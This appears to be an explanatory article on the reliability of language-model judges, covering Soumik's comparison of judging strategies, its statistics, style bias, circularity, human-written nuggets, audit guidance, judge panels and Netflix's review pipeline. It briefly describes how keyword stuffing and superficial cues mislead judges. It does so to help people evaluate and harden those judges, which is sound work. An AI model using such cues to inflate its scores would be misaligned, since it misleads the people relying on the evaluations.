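In a paper in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, Soumik compared nine ways of setting up a judge, including a plain prompt as the baseline. The experiments ran from April to June 2025. Some strategies changed the prompt to ask for step-by-step analysis or for scores on a rubric of five criteria. Others ran the judge more than once. The position swap, for example, has the judge compare two answers in both orders and declares a tie if the verdicts disagree. A combined strategy used the swap, the step-by-step analysis and the rubric.

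The table shows agreement with human labels. The first figure in each cell comes from 400 ordinary pairs of chatbot answers. The second comes from about 200 trick pairs, in which one answer is clearly better but the other has some superficial appeal.

| Judge | Plain prompt | Position swap | Step by step | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0%, 83.5% | 66.7%, 76.0% | 66.2%, 83.5% | 65.5%, 76.5% |
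| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0%, 74.0% | 58.8%, 70.0% | 65.2%, 87.0% | 69.5%, 78.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0%, 73.4% | 66.5%, 62.3% | 65.4%, 76.4% | 65.7%, 65.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0%, 66.5% | 68.0%, 60.0% | 66.0%, 70.5% | 69.5%, 53.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5%, 80.0% | 68.2%, 78.5% | 65.5%, 83.0% | 71.0%, 81.0% |

Comparing four strategies with the baseline on five judges takes 20 tests. If none of the strategies worked, about one of the 20 would still pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. Soumik therefore applied the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/20, the next below 0.05/19, and so on.

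On ordinary answers, the combined strategy's gains for Claude (11.5 points) and Gemini Flash (7.5 points) remained statistically significant at the required threshold of 0.0028. Claude's 7.3-point gain from step-by-step analysis met that threshold in a regression (p = 0.0009) but not in a simpler test (p = 0.004), so the paper reports three significant gains in some places and two in others.

The simpler test, McNemar's, uses just the helpful and harmful changes. If h verdicts turn right and w turn wrong, the statistic is:

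χ² = (|h − w| − 1)² / (h + w)

The combined strategy corrected 69 of Claude's verdicts and made 23 correct ones wrong, which gives a χ² of 45²/92, or about 22, well above the 3.84 threshold for a single test. It corrected 42 of GPT-4o's 400 verdicts but made 39 correct ones wrong, so accuracy barely changed. A sample of 400 can't reliably detect gains smaller than about 4 or 5 points, so smaller benefits for GPT-4o and Gemini Pro remain possible.

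The position swap made every judge worse on the trick pairs. When a judge gave different verdicts for the two orders, the strategy recorded a tie, which counts as wrong if one answer is clearly better. A developer could instead send those pairs to a person, which would avoid the loss of accuracy but take more human time.

Even the best result was only 71.0% agreement with people, with a kappa of 0.549. Ties account for part of the disagreement. The human labels called 97 of the 400 ordinary pairs a tie, so a judge that always picked a winner could match at most 76% of the labels. With the plain prompt, every judge but Claude called only 3% or 4% of pairs a tie. Gemini Flash's ties rose from 17 to 65 under the combined strategy, which may explain some of its gain. Claude's gain must have another explanation, because its ties fell from 98 to 50.

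A team that chooses a remedy by how much it raises agreement with people can leave the effect of a cue unchanged or make it slightly worse. The largest bias that Soumik found was style bias, the influence of formatting. The combined strategy raised Claude's agreement the most, but Claude's style bias rose from 0.68 to 0.73. Step-by-step analysis lowered that bias to 0.49.

Soumik also checked whether people share the judges' preference for formatting. Two people compared 30 pairs of texts with the same content and preferred the formatted version 57% of the time. GPT-4o preferred it 53% of the time, and the other judges 73% to 97%. The human figure is rough, because one of the two people was Soumik and they agreed on only 53% of the pairs. Still, the 40-point gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and the human figure is too large for that to explain.

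The bias also varied by subject. Claude always preferred the formatted answer in mathematics but had no preference in creative writing, so a test using only creative writing would have missed the bias.

### Guidelines for search evaluation

Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) set out guidelines for using language models in search evaluation. They warn that models can reinforce existing biases, that other researchers may be unable to reproduce the models' labels, and that assessment methods are inconsistent. They propose tests to measure each kind of harm and guardrails against it. They also propose that researchers and companies work together to build reusable test collections that include model labels.

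One danger is circularity, where the judge and the system under test work in much the same way. University of New Hampshire's *Which LLM-as-a-Judge Should I (Not) Adopt?* compares this to a child marking their own schoolwork. The judging prompt often closely resembles the prompt that produced the answer, so the judge has the same blind spots and the scores look excellent. According to the page, no rubric or system message can fix this.

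That is a strong claim, and it applies best when one model grades another. Soumik's results show that prompts can improve agreement for some judges, but higher average agreement doesn't establish that a judge can detect errors it shares with the system it grades.

The page recommends "nuggets" instead. An expert lists the specific facts that a good answer must contain, and the model only checks whether each one is there. For the query "do goldfish grow", a nugget might be that goldfish keep growing throughout their lives. A passage that merely repeats the words "goldfish" and "grow" would not match it. The safeguard depends on people writing the nuggets, and its main drawback is the time this takes. The page also warns that people may approve a model's suggested nuggets without much thought, so it suggests that they write the first ones themselves.

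A successful check against human labels doesn't stay valid indefinitely. Dietz argues that it validates a judge only for systems like those already tested, and that those systems didn't use LLM judges as components. Using a judge inside a search engine can improve it, as human assessors have confirmed for several systems, but a problem arises when a similar judge also evaluates that engine. Keyword stuffing also limits how long a check stays valid, because a judge that did well on last year's pages may do badly once page owners learn what raises its scores.

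Balog and colleagues recommend judging every system in a comparison with the same model, prompt and settings. They warn against using a model only to fill gaps in human labels. A new search engine tends to find more passages that nobody has labelled, so a lenient model would give it an advantage over older engines.

Testers also need a record of what they tested. *LLJ Cards* (2026) is a checklist for documenting a judge, with entries for the model's version, the date of access, the parts of the prompt, the calculation of the final score, the cost and the unaveraged results. The date is useful because a company can change the model behind a name. Soumik used names of this kind for the Gemini models and GPT-4o, so a later run might use different models.

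### Google's audit method

Google published guidance on LLM judges in October 2026. It recommends running the judge repeatedly to measure stability, comparing its results with those of human experts, and using more than one evaluator (Lagonsin, 2026, *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*).

Repeating a judge's evaluation is easy, and large differences between runs can reveal a vague rubric. Repetition won't detect a consistent bias, though, because a judge that always favors the longer answer is stable. *The Stability Trap* (2026) found that judges of human-resources software gave the same yes-or-no verdict more than 99% of the time, while their reasoning was as little as 19% stable on instructions that involved counting, where they made up numbers.

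The SAGE suite (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is a broader test of consistency that needs no human labels. It checks whether a judge's choice within a pair is stable and whether its choices across pairs are consistent with each other. For example, a judge that prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. The test can reject an erratic judge, but a judge that ranks everything by length would pass.

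Google recommends chance-corrected measures such as kappa for the comparison with experts. Kappa doesn't separate false positives from missed good items, so the rates of both errors should be reported with it.

The third part includes a separate evaluator for each criterion, so that polished prose is less likely to raise the score for accuracy. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* found correlations above 0.93 between popular judges' scores on most criteria, which suggests that the scores reflected one overall impression, a problem known as the halo effect. Separate requests may help, but each criterion adds another request, and a cue can still affect every score.

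Google also recommends using at least two different models, since disagreement between them can show that one has drifted. Comparing them can't reveal an error that both models make.

### What each remedy costs

The experiments on search, code review and agents tested most of the available remedies, and their costs differ a good deal:

| Remedy | Extra model requests | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
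| Withhold context | None | The judge may lose useful information |
| Warn the judge | None | It also ignores true notes, and some models get worse |
| Check claims separately | About double | It works only for claims that the judge can check |
| Filter the text | Usually one per item | Filters miss natural wording and can damage honest text |
| Use several judges | One per extra judge | Judges may share the same error |
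| Send cases to people | None | It takes staff time, and people have biases too |

Withholding biasing information from the model is the natural first step, because it takes almost no effort and doesn't depend on the model following instructions. This works for an author's name or an old score, but not for keywords inside a document, because the model has to read them to judge the text.

A warning adds just as little work, but the one in *The Judge Can Debias Itself* names the bias that the experiment then measures, and a developer may not know in advance which bias to name. The paper also describes a method in which the judge analyses its own verdict for bias and then reconsiders it, which takes extra work on every item.

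### Several judges

The benefit of several judges depends on whether they make different mistakes. If three judges each accept a bad item 10% of the time, independently, at least two of them will accept it

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

of the time. If the same keywords mislead all three on the same items, the figure stays at 10%. For this reason, Podkopaev (2026), in *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?*, recommends giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated.

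Different models usually give more varied judgments than repeated runs of one model. Apollo Research (2026), an AI safety organisation, had models score the severity of failures in 2,904 records of AI coding sessions, and found that combining different models worked better than sampling the same one repeatedly. Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to rate failures as more severe than Claude's Sonnet and Opus models did, so a developer who replaces one judge with another may have to reset the alert threshold.

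The panel's voting rule also affects its accuracy. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, a page from a centre at the National University of Singapore, gives further results from the study of student feedback. When the 14 judges decided by majority vote, their estimate of the share of valid feedback was off by as much as 14.8 points, because most of them were too lenient in the same way. Rejecting an item whenever four judges objected reduced the largest error to 2.8 points. About 9.7% of the judges' outputs were missing or malformed, and the majority vote was very sensitive to those gaps.

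That veto improved the estimated average much more than the individual marks. Jain and colleagues' statistical correction improved the average even more, but AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations* estimates that the human labelling it relies on takes about 200 hours. That may be worthwhile for a company comparing two products, but a teacher who needs to give each student the right mark would still have to check the doubtful answers.

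### Which cases should go to people

Disagreement is a convenient way to find doubtful cases. In Soumik's tests on ordinary answers, the position swap ended in a tie for 13% to 33% of pairs, depending on the judge. With Gemini Flash and the combined strategy, 16% of pairs tied, and each pair cost about a tenth of a cent to judge. At those rates, judging 10,000 pairs would cost around $10 and leave 1,600 for people to review, which would take about 53 hours at two minutes each.

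Some wrong verdicts don't look doubtful, because a cue can push the judge the same way in every run. Yu and colleagues also found a judge that was as confident in its false positives as in its correct labels. People should therefore check a random sample of the verdicts that seem reliable, as well as the doubtful ones.

Netflix combines these methods for the short sentences that explain why it recommends a film. One model writes the sentence, and a second model, the judge, passes or fails it and gives a reason. According to FORSMILE's *NetflixのAI審査員（LLM-as-a-Judge）* (2026), a Japanese account of Netflix's engineering blog, people regrade about 300 sentences each week. If the judge has drifted, a third model rewrites its rubric, and a person must approve the change. The system discards doubtful sentences, which does little harm because Netflix can show no explanation instead, but a school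 can't discard a student's answer in the same way.

Netflix hasn't published figures for how much this improved its recommendations. The weekly sample could also miss many bad sentences, because the system produced several hundred thousand explanations a week during the trial. If people found no bad sentence among 300 approved ones, up to 1% could still be bad, which is 3,000 out of 300,000.

### Testing the newest models

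Published experiments on cues tend to test older models than the ones people use. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) measured 12 biases and found that even strong judges were susceptible to several. Its examples include Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, from October 2026, uses Claude Opus 4.6, gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* measured the leniency of Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, but on ordinary answers. None of these studies covers GPT-6, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5.2.

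Newer models may well resist some older tricks. Soumik found almost no position bias in models from 2025, although earlier research had treated it as a major problem. But a more accurate judge isn't always harder to mislead, as Brown and colleagues found with Claude Opus 4.7. Extra reasoning may not solve the problem either. In Apollo Research's tests, it substantially improved small judges such as GPT-5.4 Mini but made little difference to the strongest ones.

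A team can fill this gap for its own judge. Grading 600 short items in four conditions takes 2,400 verdicts, which would cost about $2 to $36 at the prices Soumik reported. Once the team has the labelled items, it can repeat the test whenever it changes the model or the prompt.
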